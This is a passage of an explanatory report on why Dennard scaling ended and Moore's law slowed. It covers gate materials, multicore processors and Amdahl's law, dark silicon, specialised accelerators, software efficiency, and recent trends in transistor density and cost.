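| Transistor density | 2× | 2× | 2× |
| Supply voltage | 0.7× | 1× | 1× |
| Capacitance per transistor | 0.7× | 0.7× | 0.7× |
| Energy per switch | 0.36× | 0.7× | 0.7× |
| Clock speed | 1.4× | 1× | 1.4× |
| Power density | 1× | 1.4× | 2× |
| Power density after two generations | 1× | 2× | 4× |

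The fourfold rise in the last column, which covers only switching power, matches what Dennard and colleagues projected for two generations at constant voltage. They also noted that the current per unit of wire cross-section rises at the same rate. A strong enough current gradually pushes metal atoms along a wire until the wire breaks.

Chipmakers had managed with a fixed voltage when chips ran at 5 volts, but by 2004 the fastest processors were too close to the limit of air cooling for their heat output to double again.

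To stay at 50 watts, the designer of the imaginary chip has a few options:

- Run all 200 million transistors at 0.7 gigahertz.
- Keep 1 gigahertz and leave about 30 percent of the chip idle, which engineers later called dark silicon.
- Make the chip about 30 percent smaller.
- Lower the supply voltage by about 16 percent, since 0.84 squared is 0.7.

The last option keeps the transistor count, but the transistors gain less speed than under the original rule. Dennard and colleagues projected that a modest cut in voltage would let a 32-nanometre chip hold four times as many processors as a 65-nanometre chip on the same power, with each processor about 32 percent faster. Dennard scaling would have made them 100 percent faster over the same two generations. Even the 32 percent gain depended on manufacturers bringing variation under control.

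### What new materials and shapes recovered

Chipmakers reduced tunnelling by changing the gate insulator. A gate's pull on the channel depends on the insulator's thickness and its dielectric constant, k, which measures how well a material concentrates an electric field. Silicon dioxide has a constant of about 4. The hafnium-based insulator that the industry adopted has a constant six to eight times higher, according to Physics Today's *Semiconductor industry switches to hafnium based transistors*. A layer of it can therefore be several times thicker and still attract the same charge, so electrons rarely tunnel through it.

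Intel and its rivals began looking for such "high-k" materials in the mid-1990s. For the first two years, every material Intel tried trapped stray charge, so the test devices behaved differently each time they were charged. Intel's engineers traced the problem to uneven surfaces and solved it by depositing the insulator one atomic layer at a time. The resulting transistors were slow and hard to switch on, because vibrations in the new insulator scattered the electrons passing beneath it and the silicon gate bonded badly with the insulator. A metal gate, which has hundreds of times more electrons than a silicon one, shielded the channel from the vibrations and bonded better. Intel needed a different metal for each of the two kinds of transistor in CMOS, and it had to add the gate late in manufacturing because the heat of earlier steps would have damaged it.

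The new transistors went into production in 2007, at the 45-nanometre node. They cut leakage through the gate by more than a factor of 10. Compared with Intel's 65-nanometre transistors, they carried either 25 percent more current at the same leakage below the threshold or the same current with less than a fifth of that leakage. But the 60-millivolt limit still applied, and Dennard and colleagues had calculated that better insulators would soon help less. Even beneath an insulator equivalent to 0.5 nanometres of oxide, the electrons in a switched-off transistor sit far enough below the surface to add the equivalent of another 0.45 nanometres. They concluded that the gate would eventually have to wrap around the channel.

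Chipmakers wrapped the gate around more of the channel in two steps. In a FinFET, which Intel introduced at its 22-nanometre node in 2011, the channel is a thin upright fin with the gate on three sides. In a gate-all-around transistor, the channel is a stack of thin silicon sheets with the gate on all four sides of each. Samsung began making gate-all-around chips in 2022, and TSMC's 2-nanometre node and Intel's 18A followed in 2025.

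A gate on several sides controls the barrier better and brings m close to 1. Wingard told Semiconductor Engineering that FinFETs reduced leakage almost tenfold at a given threshold, but he called this "a one-time gain", because leakage rises again as gates shrink. Under the leakage formula, moving from an m of 1.3 to a perfect 1 lets the threshold fall by 23 percent at the same leakage. Dennard scaling needs a 30 percent cut in every generation, so even a perfect gate would provide less than one generation's reduction. Power density also continued to rise. Intel's first FinFETs used less power per transistor than the flat transistors before them but more per unit of area, and heat escapes from a narrow fin less easily than from a flat channel.

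These changes recovered little of the lost voltage scaling. The nominal supply voltage was about 1 to 1.2 volts at the 90-nanometre node of 2003. It had fallen to roughly 0.7 volts by the 14-nanometre node of 2014, and it is still around 0.7 at the leading nodes of 2025 and 2026, though a desktop processor still goes well above 1 volt at its top clock speed. Going from 1.2 volts to 0.7 cut the energy of a switch about threefold in more than twenty years. If the voltage had fallen by 30 percent at each of the ten steps between the 90-nanometre and 2-nanometre nodes, it would now be below 0.04 volts, which is too little to change a transistor's current even tenfold.

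Replacing the silicon transistor would not necessarily help either. The National Research Council warned in 2011 that many of the candidate replacements also use a thermal barrier to hold back electrons, so they would face power limits too.

### When did it fail?

Intel had planned to follow its Pentium 4 with faster versions of the same design. Semiconductor Digest's *Intel drops products, refocuses on "dual core"* (2004) reported that on 7 May 2004 Intel dropped the next version, Tejas, and a related server chip, Jayhawk. Intel planned instead to put two processors on one chip, starting in 2005. R&D World's *Intel Scraps Tejas, Will Focus On Dual-Core Processors* linked the decision to the difficulty of making high-frequency processors at 90 nanometres and to the power they used. It also reported that the dual-core schedule had moved up by 12 to 18 months.

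Later that month Intel acknowledged that it had hit a "thermal wall", according to the New York Times' *Intel's Big Shift After Hitting Technical Wall* (2004). Bernard Meyerson, a chief technologist at IBM, told the newspaper, "Classical scaling is dead". In October Intel also gave up on a 4-gigahertz Pentium. Its fastest processor at the time ran at 3.6 gigahertz. Silicon Semiconductor's *Intel stops the clock race* (2004) presented this as a further sign that scaling was breaking down.

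Other sources date the breakdown later. Semiconductor Engineering dates it to 2005, when the threshold voltage began to flatten and power density to rise. The Shape of Code gives 2007, the year of Intel's new insulator, and says that clock speeds stopped rising then. But 2007 is late for the breakdown itself, because supply voltages had been falling too slowly since the 180-nanometre node, the insulator had stopped getting thinner in 2003, and Intel had cancelled its fast processors in 2004. The new insulator relieved one of the causes. The most defensible date for fast processors is 2003, when Intel put the 90-nanometre node into production. Dennard and colleagues found that lowering the supply and threshold voltages no longer helped at that node.

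### How far did engineers see it coming?

Engineers had known about the underlying problem since the 1974 paper, and by the mid-1990s they could roughly predict when it would start to matter. In *CMOS scaling for high performance and low power*, Davari, Dennard and Shahidi (1995) set out a ten-year guideline for shrinking transistors from 0.25-micron channels at 2.5 volts to channels shorter than 0.1 microns at 1 volt, close to where the supply voltage of fast processors stopped falling. They warned that lowering the threshold voltage along with the supply voltage would greatly raise standby power, so designers would have to give up some performance or change their methods.

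They described a low-power path, which stayed close to Dennard's original rule and gave up some speed, and a high-speed path, which raised power density fourfold. The industry mostly chose the high-speed path. They expected scaling to make circuits about 7 times faster than those built with 0.6-micron transistors at 5 volts, and to cut the energy per operation more than a hundredfold.

The warnings became more specific as the limit got closer. *MOS Scaling* (1998), published in Intel's technical journal, said that the trends of the previous ten years would be "extremely difficult if not impossible to maintain" without new methods. In 2002, Taur predicted that standby and switching power would rise steeply below 100 nanometres, but showed that transistors could still shrink to 20-nanometre channels.

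Product plans took longer to change. The industry's joint forecast, the International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors, warned in 1999 of a possible wall at around 100 nanometres by 2005, and its 2001 edition moved the date up to as early as 2003. Yet as late as 2005, the roadmap's targets still had clock speeds rising about 17 percent a year, in step with transistor speed, through 2022. The 2007 edition cut the long-run rate to about 8 percent a year and, for the first time, listed the power a chip can use among the limits on clock speed.

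## What happened to processors when clock speeds stopped rising?

After 2004, processor makers used their extra transistors to add cores. A core is a complete processor that can run a program by itself, and a multicore chip has several. The first multicore designs ran at lower clock speeds than the Pentium 4, according to Flamm, and designers concentrated on completing more instructions in each cycle. Chips kept getting faster, but how much buyers gained now depended on whether their programs could use more than one core.

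### Why not one bigger core?

Several slow cores can do more work than one fast core on the same power. In the earlier example with a fixed threshold, lowering the supply voltage from 1 volt to 0.7 made switching 1.12 times slower and cut the energy per switch to 49 percent. A core's switching power therefore falls to 0.49 ÷ 1.12, or 44 percent of its original value. Two such cores together use 88 percent of the original core's power and do 1.8 times as much work in the same time, if the work can be split between them.

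A single core's performance grows much more slowly than its size. Designers have long used Pollack's rule, a rule of thumb that performance grows with the square root of a core's complexity. Danowitz and colleagues checked it against their processor database and found slightly smaller gains. In their fit, doubling a core's area raises performance by about 38 percent, and doubling its transistor count raises it by about 29 percent.

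Part of the reason is that a large core relies on predictions that can be wrong. It works on many instructions at once, so it must predict which way the program will go at each branch, a point where the program chooses between two paths. *A New Golden Age for Computer Architecture* (2019), by John Hennessy and David Patterson, gives the example of a core with a 15-stage pipeline that starts four instructions per cycle. It can have 60 instructions in progress, about 15 of which are branches. To have a 90 percent chance of predicting all 15 correctly, it must be right 99.3 percent of the time on each one, because 0.993 to the 15th power is about 0.9. Few ordinary programs are that predictable. When a prediction is wrong, the core discards the work that depended on it, and the energy used for that work is wasted.

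Before 2005, better design had contributed about as much to processor performance as better manufacturing. Danowitz and colleagues separated the two by estimating how fast each old processor would run if a modern factory made it. They scaled its clock speed by the improvement in gate delay. They also quadrupled the cache (fast memory on the chip) for each doubling of clock speed, because main memory has sped up far less than transistors and the larger cache keeps the share of time spent waiting for data the same. By this estimate, faster transistors and better design account for nearly equal shares of the gain since the 80386 of 1985, with design and better software together contributing about a hundredfold.

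The same data help explain why clock speeds stalled even though transistors kept getting faster. Designers went back to shorter pipelines with more work in each stage, which saves energy but requires a slower clock. For several years, faster transistors only offset that slowdown. Individual cores still improved with each new design after 2005, even after the team controlled for clock speed and cache size. The team credits changes such as extra arithmetic units and moving the memory controller onto the processor chip.

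### Amdahl's law

Most programs have some steps that must happen one after another. Amdahl's law, named after the computer designer Gene Amdahl, gives the most that extra cores can do for such a program:

speedup = 1 ÷ ((1 − f) + f ÷ N)

- f is the share of the running time, on one core, that can be split among cores.
- N is the number of cores.

Suppose a job takes 100 minutes on one core, and 90 of those minutes can be split evenly among cores. On 4 cores the 90 minutes shrink to 22.5 and the other 10 don't change, so the job takes 32.5 minutes. It takes 15.6 minutes on 16 cores and 11.4 on 64. No number of cores can bring it below 10 minutes. The table gives the speedup for this program and two others.

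| Share that can be split | 4 cores | 16 cores | 64 cores | Unlimited cores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.6× | 1.9× | 2.0× | 2× |
| 90% | 3.1× | 6.4× | 8.8× | 10× |
| 99% | 3.9× | 13.9× | 39× | 100× |

Under Amdahl's law, going from 16 cores to 64 takes four times the silicon but makes a program that is 90 percent parallel only 37 percent faster. Even this overstates the speedup, because the formula ignores the time cores spend exchanging data and waiting for each other.

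Some work divides easily among cores. A web server handling thousands of unrelated requests, for example, can give each core its own request. Engineers call such jobs "embarrassingly parallel". Programmers have to rewrite other software to use multiple cores, and Flamm points out that this costs more than waiting for the next generation of cheap hardware used to. Faster clocks had sped up existing programs without any rewriting.

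### What the SPEC benchmarks recorded

The usual measures of processor performance are sets of test programs published by the Standard Performance Evaluation Corporation (SPEC), a non-profit. The integer tests cover work such as compiling code, compressing video and searching gene sequences. The floating-point tests cover arithmetic-heavy work such as weather prediction and fluid dynamics. Each set has a "speed" version, which measures how quickly a processor finishes one program at a time, and a "rate" version, which runs several copies of a program at once so that the score reflects the work of every core.

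Flamm used the scores of Intel desktop processors to estimate annual growth:

| Period | Integer, speed | Floating point, speed | Integer, rate | Floating point, rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1995–2000 | 58% | 64% | 62% | 72% |
| 2000–2004 | 33% | 34% | 47% | 40% |
| 2005–2012 | 17% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| 2013–2016 | 17% | 24% | 24% | 25% |

At 58 percent a year, performance doubles every 18 months, which was David House's figure. At 33 percent it doubles in about two and a half years, and at 17 percent in almost four and a half. Ten years of growth at 58 percent multiplies integer speed by about 97, compared with about 5 at 17 percent. Much of the slowdown came between 2000 and 2004, before Intel gave up on faster clocks.

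Byrne, Oliner and Sichel (2017), in *How Fast Are Semiconductor Prices Falling?*, estimated a higher figure, 29 percent a year for 2004 to 2013, also for Intel desktop chips. Most of the difference comes from their use of the rate version. Flamm's figure is about 25 percent on that version, compared with 17 percent otherwise.

The remaining difference of a few points probably comes from the starting dates. Their series begins in 2004, when desktop chips still had one core, so it includes the jump to two. Flamm's estimate starts in June 2005, just after the first dual-core chips appeared. One doubling over nine years adds 8 percent a year, so even part of that jump would account for the difference.

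Someone running one program that cannot be split gained about 17 percent a year in performance, while someone running many separate jobs gained 25 to 29 percent. Both rates are well below the pace of the late 1990s.

Even the 17 percent probably overstates how much the hardware improved, because compilers, the programs that translate source code into processor instructions, also improved. Danowitz and colleagues found that scores on one SPEC program, Libquantum, rose 18-fold on the same Intel processor design because compiler writers learned to optimise the loop where the program spends most of its time. Many companies also submitted "speed" results using a compiler setting that automatically spreads a program over several cores. That may be why the speed and rate figures for floating-point work are almost the same after 2005.

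Growth in integer speed slowed again after the period Flamm studied. Hennessy and Patterson's chart of integer scores shows growth of only about 3 percent a year by 2018, a rate that doubles speed every 20 years. Some of the slowdown was specific to Intel, which introduced its 14-nanometre node in 2014 and was still waiting for the next one when Flamm wrote.

### Dark silicon

Adding cores helps only if the chip can power them. With the voltage nearly fixed, part of each new chip may have to stay idle. This part is called dark silicon. Hadi Esmaeilzadeh, whose work made the term widely known, defines it in a 2013 MIRI interview, *Hadi Esmaeilzadeh on Dark Silicon*, as the fraction of a chip that has to be off at all times because of power limits.

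Esmaeilzadeh, Blem and colleagues (2011), in *Dark Silicon and the End of Multicore Scaling*, tried to predict how large that fraction would become. They combined three models:

- **Transistors.** They took forecasts of clock speed, voltage and capacitance from the 45-nanometre node to the 8-nanometre node. One set came from the industry's roadmap and a more cautious one from Shekhar Borkar of Intel.
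- **Cores.** They collected data on 152 real processors, used 20 made at 45 nanometres to find the least power and area that a core of a given speed needs, and then scaled those curves to later nodes.
- **Whole chips.** They used an extended form of Amdahl's law that also covers caches and memory. It estimated performance on 12 parallel test programs, such as video encoding and option pricing, in which between 75 and 99.99 percent of the work could be split.

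They fixed the power budget at 125 watts and the area at 111 square millimetres, the amounts used by the four cores of a top Intel desktop chip of 2008. For each node they then tried every kind of core on the curve, adding cores until the chip ran out of area or power, or until doubling the number of cores raised performance by less than 10 percent. They tested designs resembling ordinary processors and others resembling graphics chips. Some had one large core for the steps that cannot be split and many small ones for the rest.

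The follow-up article, Esmaeilzadeh, Blem and colleagues (2013), in *Power Challenges May End the Multicore Era*, gives these results for the five generations from 45 to 8 nanometres:

| | Industry roadmap | Cautious forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Clock speed | 3.85× | 1.34× |
| Supply voltage | 0.62× | 0.84× |
| Power per core | 0.12× | 0.22× |
| Average speedup on parallel programs | 7.9× | 3.7× |
| Speedup per year over ten years | 23% | 14% |

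Doubling performance with every generation would have given a 32-fold increase. Under the roadmap's assumptions, 21 percent of the chip would be dark, meaning powered off, at 22 nanometres, and more than half would be dark at 8 nanometres.

Over five generations, 32 copies of a core fit where one did before. If each uses 0.12 times the old power, running them all takes 3.8 times the power budget, so about three quarters must stay off, or dark. The dark share in the model is smaller because a designer can switch to slower cores that use less energy per operation.

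Power was not the main constraint, though. When the team raised the power limit to 500 watts and left the programs alone, eight of the 12 still ran no more than 10 times faster than on the 2008 chip. When they kept 125 watts and assumed that 99 percent of every program could run in parallel, most ran only about 15 times faster. The best design at 8 nanometres had 442 cores, but 35 cores gave 90 percent of its speedup. A designer could therefore have powered some of the "dark" silicon in these projections, but would have had no good use for it. The team counted all area that the best design left unused as dark, whatever the reason, and expected companies to build smaller chips instead of selling half-dark ones.

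### How the forecast compares with real chips

The overall performance forecast was fairly accurate. Flamm's rate figures, 24 to 25 percent a year up to 2016, are near the optimistic end of the projected 14 to 23 percent. But the rate test is easier because it runs separate copies of a program and so largely avoids Amdahl's law. Performance probably grew more slowly on programs that have to coordinate work across cores.

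The roadmap's transistor forecasts were far too optimistic. Esmaeilzadeh and colleagues calculated from them that an Intel laptop processor that ran at 3.06 gigahertz would reach 11.78 gigahertz if made at 8 nanometres, though they doubted that chips would achieve the power savings this assumed. The fastest desktop chips today reach about 6 gigahertz in short bursts.

Core counts grew more slowly than the industry had promised. According to lecture slides from Simon Fraser University, the number of cores rose about 1.4 times per generation instead of doubling as expected. A 4-core chip at 65 nanometres was followed two generations later, at 32 nanometres, by a chip with 8 cores, not 16.

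Dark silicon did appear, but mostly as chips running slower. Flamm describes multicore PCs "throttling" when a heavy job uses every core. The chip reaches its temperature limit and either lowers its clock speed or idles some cores. Danowitz and colleagues had already noticed that processors often reach their top clock speed only when the other cores are idle, so the whole chip often cannot sustain its advertised speed.

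The fixed power budget was the assumption that failed most clearly. According to TechInsights' *It's Getting Hot In Here*, 300 watts once seemed the upper limit for a high-end chip. Nvidia's main data-centre chips went from 300 watts to 400–500 and then to 700. Rob Aitken of the chip designer Arm says in Semiconductor Engineering's *More Options, Less Dark Silicon* that mobile chips also draw more power than they did 15 years earlier, partly because batteries are better and partly because a larger area spreads the heat. Companies that can pay for better cooling can run more of a chip's transistors at once, but the extra computing still has to be worth the cost of the electricity.

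Designers have also found several ways to use silicon that they cannot run at full speed.

**Slower cores.** Running every core slowly usually beats running half of them fast and leaving the rest off, for the reason given at the start of this section. *Dark Silicon is Sub-Optimal and Avoidable* (Bin Sohail, Thottethodi and Vijaykumar, 2011) disputes the dark-silicon forecasts. Server chips have mostly taken the slower approach. Intel's Xeon Phi 7290F, listed in Torrellas (2016), *Toward Extreme-Scale Processor Chips*, has 72 cores and a 260-watt limit, or 3.6 watts per core, compared with about 31 watts per core in the desktop chip that Esmaeilzadeh and colleagues used as a baseline. AMD's largest server processor of 2024 has 192 cores and a 500-watt limit, or about 2.6 watts per core. Such chips suit work that splits easily but do little for a program that depends on one fast core. There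 is also a limit to the power saved by slowing cores, because the supply voltage cannot fall much further once it nears the threshold voltage.

Chip designers made caches larger because memory cells change state much less often than logic, so cache fills area without adding much switching power. The performance gain is modest. Esmaeilzadeh and colleagues found that the best share of the chip for cache was between 20 and 50 percent, depending on the program, and that using each program's best share improved performance by at most 20 percent over giving cache 30 percent of the chip for every program.

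If part of a chip has to be off anyway, it can hold specialised circuits that do one job very efficiently and are needed only occasionally. Hardavellas (2012) proposed "a sea of specialized cores", with each program switching on only the ones that suit it. Phone chips now work somewhat like this, with separate blocks for video, photographs and radio signals.

Packaging has made some dark silicon unnecessary. Many companies now build processors from chiplets, smaller pieces of silicon joined in one package, which lets them leave out blocks that a customer does not need. A single large chip would carry those blocks switched off. Semiconductor Engineering also reports idleness that more power would not fix. Nick Ni of AMD says that AI hardware running a real model often uses far less than 40 percent of its capacity because data do not arrive fast enough.

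### The case for specialised hardware

Hennessy and Patterson argue that specialised hardware should now be the main source of progress. They call such designs domain-specific architectures, meaning processors built for one family of tasks, such as graphics or neural networks, that can still run different programs within it. A general-purpose core spends much of its energy on deciding what to do next, and a chip for a narrower job can drop a lot of that machinery. Slides by Hennessy give four sources of the gain:

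- **Simpler parallelism.** One instruction can direct many identical calculations at once. The compiler can also fix the order of work in advance, so the chip needs less hardware for predicting and reordering instructions.
- **Better use of memory.** An ordinary processor guesses which data to keep close by. If the pattern of a task is known, the program can move the data itself just before it needs them.
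- **Less precision.** Many tasks, neural networks among them, work well with numbers of 8 or 16 bits in place of 32 or 64. Shorter numbers need smaller circuits and flip fewer wires.
- **Matching languages.** Programmers describe the task in a language designed for it, which makes it easier for a compiler to find the parallel work.

*Domain-Specific Hardware Accelerators*, an article in Communications of the ACM, reports that Darwin, an accelerator for assembling genomes, is up to 15,000 times faster than an ordinary processor at one version of that task. Programmers usually have to rework the method to get such results, because once calculation takes almost no time or energy, fetching data from memory becomes the bottleneck and the program has to fetch less. In a 2018 talk abstract published by O'Reilly, Patterson predicted that machine-learning chips would improve faster than Moore's original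 forecast of a doubling every year.

The main objection is that moving a task onto specialised hardware gives a big gain only once, after which the task improves about as fast as the underlying manufacturing. Lecture slides from the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2019) on a paper about the "accelerator wall" separate the gains from better transistors from those due to better design, and attribute almost all of the lasting gains to the transistors. Designers find the easy improvements in the first few versions of a specialised chip, and adding more calculating units eventually runs into the same power limit that other chips face. Hennessy and Patterson's examples are consistent with this, since they mostly compare a specialised chip with a general one and give little evidence of how quickly later versions improve. The best available test is how AI chips have performed since then.

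### Faster software on the same chips

Programmers can also get more from existing hardware. While processors sped up by 50 percent a year, few people had reason to make programs efficient, and a lot of waste built up. In *There's plenty of room at the Top*, Leiserson, Thompson and colleagues (2020) call software, algorithms and hardware design the "Top" of computing, as opposed to the physics and manufacturing at the bottom.

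Their main example is multiplying two square tables of numbers, each with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns. This takes about 137 billion additions and multiplications. They ran seven versions on the same 18-core Intel machine:

| Version | Running time | Speedup over Python |
|---|---|---|
| Python | about 7 hours | 1× |
| Java | 40 minutes | 11× |
| C | 9 minutes | 47× |
| C, using all the cores | 70 seconds | 366× |
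| Work split into blocks that fit in the caches | 3.8 seconds | 6,727× |
| Plus vector instructions chosen by the compiler | 1.1 seconds | 23,224× |
| Plus vector instructions chosen by hand | 0.41 seconds | 62,806× |

Python is slow here because another program, the interpreter, runs it step by step, whereas a compiler translates C into the processor's own instructions beforehand. Using all 18 cores makes the C version only about eight times faster at first, because the cores spend most of their time waiting for data. Reordering the work so that each core reuses data already in its cache gives another 18-fold gain. With the addition of vector instructions, which perform the same operation on several numbers at once, the program runs more than 1,300 times faster than the original C version, entirely because it has been fitted to features the chip already had.

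At 17 percent a year, hardware alone would take about 70 years to deliver a 62,806-fold gain. But the example is extreme. PyPy's *Repeating a Matrix Multiplication Benchmark* (2018), which repeated a similar comparison shown by Hennessy and Patterson, calls the results "very exaggerated" because Python is completely unsuited to this problem. People who multiply large tables in Python normally call a library that already includes most of these steps. Few programs are as regular as this one.

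Waste in ordinary software comes more often from layers of general-purpose tools, each built on others, which programmers use to save time. *Software Engineering Can Save Us From the End of Moore's Law*, an IEEE Spectrum article by members of the same team, calculates that a program with 20 layers, each 80 percent as efficient as a custom solution, is about 100 times slower than it could be. The exact figure is 87, and real layers vary widely, but small losses do multiply this way.

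Leiserson and colleagues expect these gains to be "opportunistic, uneven, and sporadic," with diminishing returns, rather than a smooth replacement for Moore's law. The fastest version of their matrix program already runs at about 40 percent of the machine's theoretical maximum speed, so rewriting the same calculation could make it at most two and a half times faster on that machine.

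## Are transistors still getting denser and cheaper?

Extra cores, larger caches and specialised circuits all use more transistors, so they work as remedies only if chipmakers can keep fitting more transistors into each square millimetre at a price buyers will pay. Transistors are still getting denser, but the leading factories now take almost six years to double the density of logic circuits, and on-chip memory is shrinking more slowly. It is harder to tell whether transistors are still getting cheaper, because few companies publish their costs and the best-known figures conflict.

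### How often new nodes arrive

In the mid-1990s, the industry moved from a new node every three years to one every two, partly by plan. Flamm traces the change to SEMATECH, a research consortium of American chipmakers, which sponsored a shared roadmap in the early 1990s. A new node needs new optics, materials and design software, and suppliers used the roadmap to have them ready at the same time. Intel was three years behind the memory-chip makers in 1991. It caught up in 1997 by launching a node every two years while the rest of the industry still took three.

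Intel kept up this pace until its 14-nanometre node of 2014. Under its "tick-tock" schedule, it introduced a new node one year and a new processor design on the same node the next. In 2015 it forecast a three-year wait for 10 nanometres, but volume production started only in late 2019, more than five years after 14 nanometres.

Much of that delay was specific to Intel. TSMC introduced its 7-nanometre node in 2018, 5 nanometres in 2020, 3 nanometres at the end of 2022 and 2 nanometres in late 2025, so the gap between its nodes has grown from two years to about three. After GlobalFoundries, a large contract manufacturer, dropped its 7-nanometre node in August 2018, only Intel, Samsung and TSMC were still trying to keep up. GlobalFoundries said most of its customers had no plans for such chips.

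### How much density each node adds

Intel's processors fell short of the theoretical doubling of transistor density at each new node, even in the good years. Between the 130-nanometre node of 2002 and the 22-nanometre node of 2012, the average area per transistor fell by 38 percent per node, according to Intel's own figures. Doubling density requires a 50 percent cut, and Flamm attributes the shortfall mainly to the increasingly complex wiring between transistors. A 38 percent cut raises density 1.6-fold, which at two years per node means a doubling about every three years.

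The newest gains in density are much smaller. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC begins quietly volume production of 2nm class chips* lists the company's own figures. Chips made at N2, its 2-nanometre node, hold 15 percent more transistors per unit of area than chips made at N3E, its improved 3-nanometre node from two years earlier. For chips that contain only logic, the gain is up to 20 percent. The next node, A16, adds another 7 to 10 percent. If density grew by 15 percent every two years, it would take about ten years to double.

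That comparison is a little harsh because it covers a single weak step. Peak logic density, the density of the most tightly packed logic cells a node allows, can be compared over a longer period. Apple's A14 phone processor of 2020, made at TSMC's 5-nanometre node, has 11.8 billion transistors on 88 square millimetres, or 134 million per square millimetre. SemiAnalysis' *Apple's A14 Packs 134 Million Transistors/mm²* puts this at 78 percent of the theoretical density, which implies a peak of about 172 million. For N2, All About Industries' *The 2-Nanometer Process and the Performance Trap* gives a TechInsights figure of 313 million. Peak density therefore rose about 1.8-fold in five years, a rate that would double it in just under six. This result is approximate because the two figures come from different analysts.

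Intel's 18A has a density of 238 million transistors per square millimetre and Samsung's 2-nanometre node has 231 million, according to All About Industries, about a quarter less than TSMC's N2. Apple already uses N2 for the A20 Pro, the processor in the iPhone 18 Pro, according to TechInsights.

### Memory cells

A processor's cache is made of static random-access memory (SRAM), which usually stores each bit in a cell of six transistors. These cells are hard to shrink because their tiny transistors vary so much from one to the next.

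TSMC's SRAM memory cell took up 0.027 square microns at 7 nanometres, according to SemiWiki. *SRAM scaling isn't dead after all* gives 0.021 at both 5 and 3 nanometres, and 0.0175 at 2 nanometres (N2). A block of memory also needs circuits to read and write the cells, which take up about a third of its area. Including these circuits, memory density rose from 25 million bits per square millimetre in 2018 to 38 million in 2025. At that rate it doubles about every twelve years, half as fast as logic.

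This affects the whole chip, because cache accounts for 40 to 70 percent of a processor's transistors, according to Digital Trends' *The death of Moore's Law is finally starting to stink*. TSMC advertised a 1.8-fold density gain for its 5-nanometre node, but Apple's A14 was only 1.49 times as dense as its predecessor. SemiAnalysis attributed the shortfall to the slow shrinking of SRAM.

TSMC's own figure of a 1.15-fold density increase for N2 applies to a chip that is 50 percent logic, 30 percent SRAM and 20 percent analogue circuits, which handle continuously varying signals such as radio waves. If the logic and SRAM each become 1.2 times as dense and the analogue part does not shrink, the new chip needs 0.5 ÷ 1.2 + 0.3 ÷ 1.2 + 0.2 = 0.87 of the old area, so it is 1.15 times as dense. Even doubling the logic density would make this chip only about 1.33 times as dense if the other parts stayed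 the same size. A second doubling would add less, because logic would by then take up a smaller share of the area.

Designers have responded by moving memory off the main chip. AMD stacks an extra piece of silicon full of cache on some of its processors. This leaves more room for the cores, and AMD can make the cache at an older, cheaper node.

### Why counts of transistors per chip disagree

Moore's law is about the number of transistors per chip, which can grow without an increase in density if manufacturers make chips bigger. Two surveys of real products reached opposite conclusions.

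Sun, Bohm Agostini and colleagues (2019), in *Summarizing CPU and GPU Design Trends with Product Data*, collected data on 4,031 processors (CPUs) and graphics processors (GPUs) that Intel, AMD and Nvidia had released since January 2000. They concluded that transistor counts were still growing exponentially and that CPUs were still following their pre-2014 trend. But Intel had stopped publishing transistor counts, so the CPU trend after 2014 is based largely on AMD's large high-end chips.

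*What's next for computing?* (Koomey, 2026) presents first results from a new processor database that Koomey built with colleagues at MIT. Its main chart shows that the number of transistors on CPUs grew more slowly from 1975 to 2025 than a doubling every two years, and Koomey concludes that Moore's law is "definitely slowing". The post gives no growth rate. The chart's regression line covers all fifty years, so it can show that average growth was below that pace but not when growth slowed. A date for the slowdown has to be read from the yearly averages.

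Koomey's data cover six more years, and the missing Intel chips weaken the earlier finding for CPUs. But the answer also depends on several choices about what to count.

Graphics work splits easily among thousands of small cores, so a GPU designer can use nearly any number of extra transistors. A CPU designer runs into Amdahl's law much sooner. Growth in transistors per CPU can therefore slow partly because buyers would gain little from more of them, even if factories could supply them. Sun and colleagues found that the largest GPUs were growing in area, and that smaller transistors alone could not have kept GPU transistor counts on trend.

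Koomey plots the geometric mean of each year's CPUs, which keeps a few giant chips from dominating. Sun and colleagues noted that manufacturers use new nodes for expensive products first and keep making cheap ones at old nodes. As a result, the average chip can fall behind while the record keeps rising.

A die is a single piece of silicon, and a package may hold several. Sun and colleagues counted a package of closely linked dies as one chip, because programmers can treat it as one, but if a circuit board carried separate GPUs they counted only one of them. Counting by package or by die makes a large difference for recent AI chips. Nvidia's H100, from 2022, has 80 billion transistors on one die, and its 2024 successor, Blackwell, has 208 billion on two. Transistors per package grew by a factor of 2.6 in those two years, well above the doubling that Moore's law predicts, but transistors per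 die grew by a factor of only 1.3.

Nvidia joined two dies because its GPUs were approaching the largest area that a lithography machine can print in one exposure, according to *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026). Two dies use twice as much silicon, which adds to the cost. Launch prices for the company's data-centre GPUs rose by 14.8 percent a year from 2007 to 2025, and prices for the fastest GPU of each year rose by 22.7 percent a year. The standard wording of Moore's law allows only a minimal rise in cost, so fitting more transistors into a larger package is not enough to satisfy it.

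### Did the law ever hold?

Tuomi argued in *The Lives and Death of Moore's Law* (2002) that the law could not be ending because it "never was valid". One of his reasons was that its meaning kept changing. In 1965 Moore described the chips with the lowest cost per component, but in 1975 he described the most complex chips available. By 1979 his curve had become an upper limit on components per chip, and most of the Intel chips he plotted had between a tenth and a thousandth as many components as the limit allowed.

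Tuomi also found an inconsistency in the 1975 paper. Moore's latest data point was a memory chip that stored 16,384 bits. He plotted it at roughly 32,000 components but used about 64,000 in his calculations. He credited "device and circuit cleverness" with a hundredfold gain, which was what remained after he accounted for bigger chips and finer lines. With 32,000 components, the remainder would have been about fiftyfold. Intel did not sell a 64-kilobit chip until 1979.

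Ray Kurzweil, an inventor known for forecasts of accelerating technological change, replied that the exact doubling time mattered less than the fact that growth was exponential, and that the trend in computing power per dollar was more important. The long record partly supports both positions. Intel's first microprocessor, the 4004 of 1971, had 2,300 transistors, and its Pentium 4 of 2000 had 42 million, which is a doubling every two years on average. Tuomi was right that the popular 18-month version of Moore's law does not fit and that the pace varied. But a two-year doubling, with some unevenness, describes Intel's processors in that period quite well, and recent growth looks slow by comparison.

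### What determines the cost of a transistor

Factories make chips on wafers, thin discs of silicon, and cut them apart afterwards. The cost of a transistor follows from two quantities:

cost per transistor = wafer cost per unit of good area × area per transistor

"Good" area excludes chips with defects, so a factory that ruins fewer chips has a lower cost per unit of good area. If a new node halves the area per transistor and the cost of processing a wafer stays the same, the cost per transistor also halves. It then falls 21 percent a year if a new node arrives every three years, or 29 percent a year if one arrives every two years.

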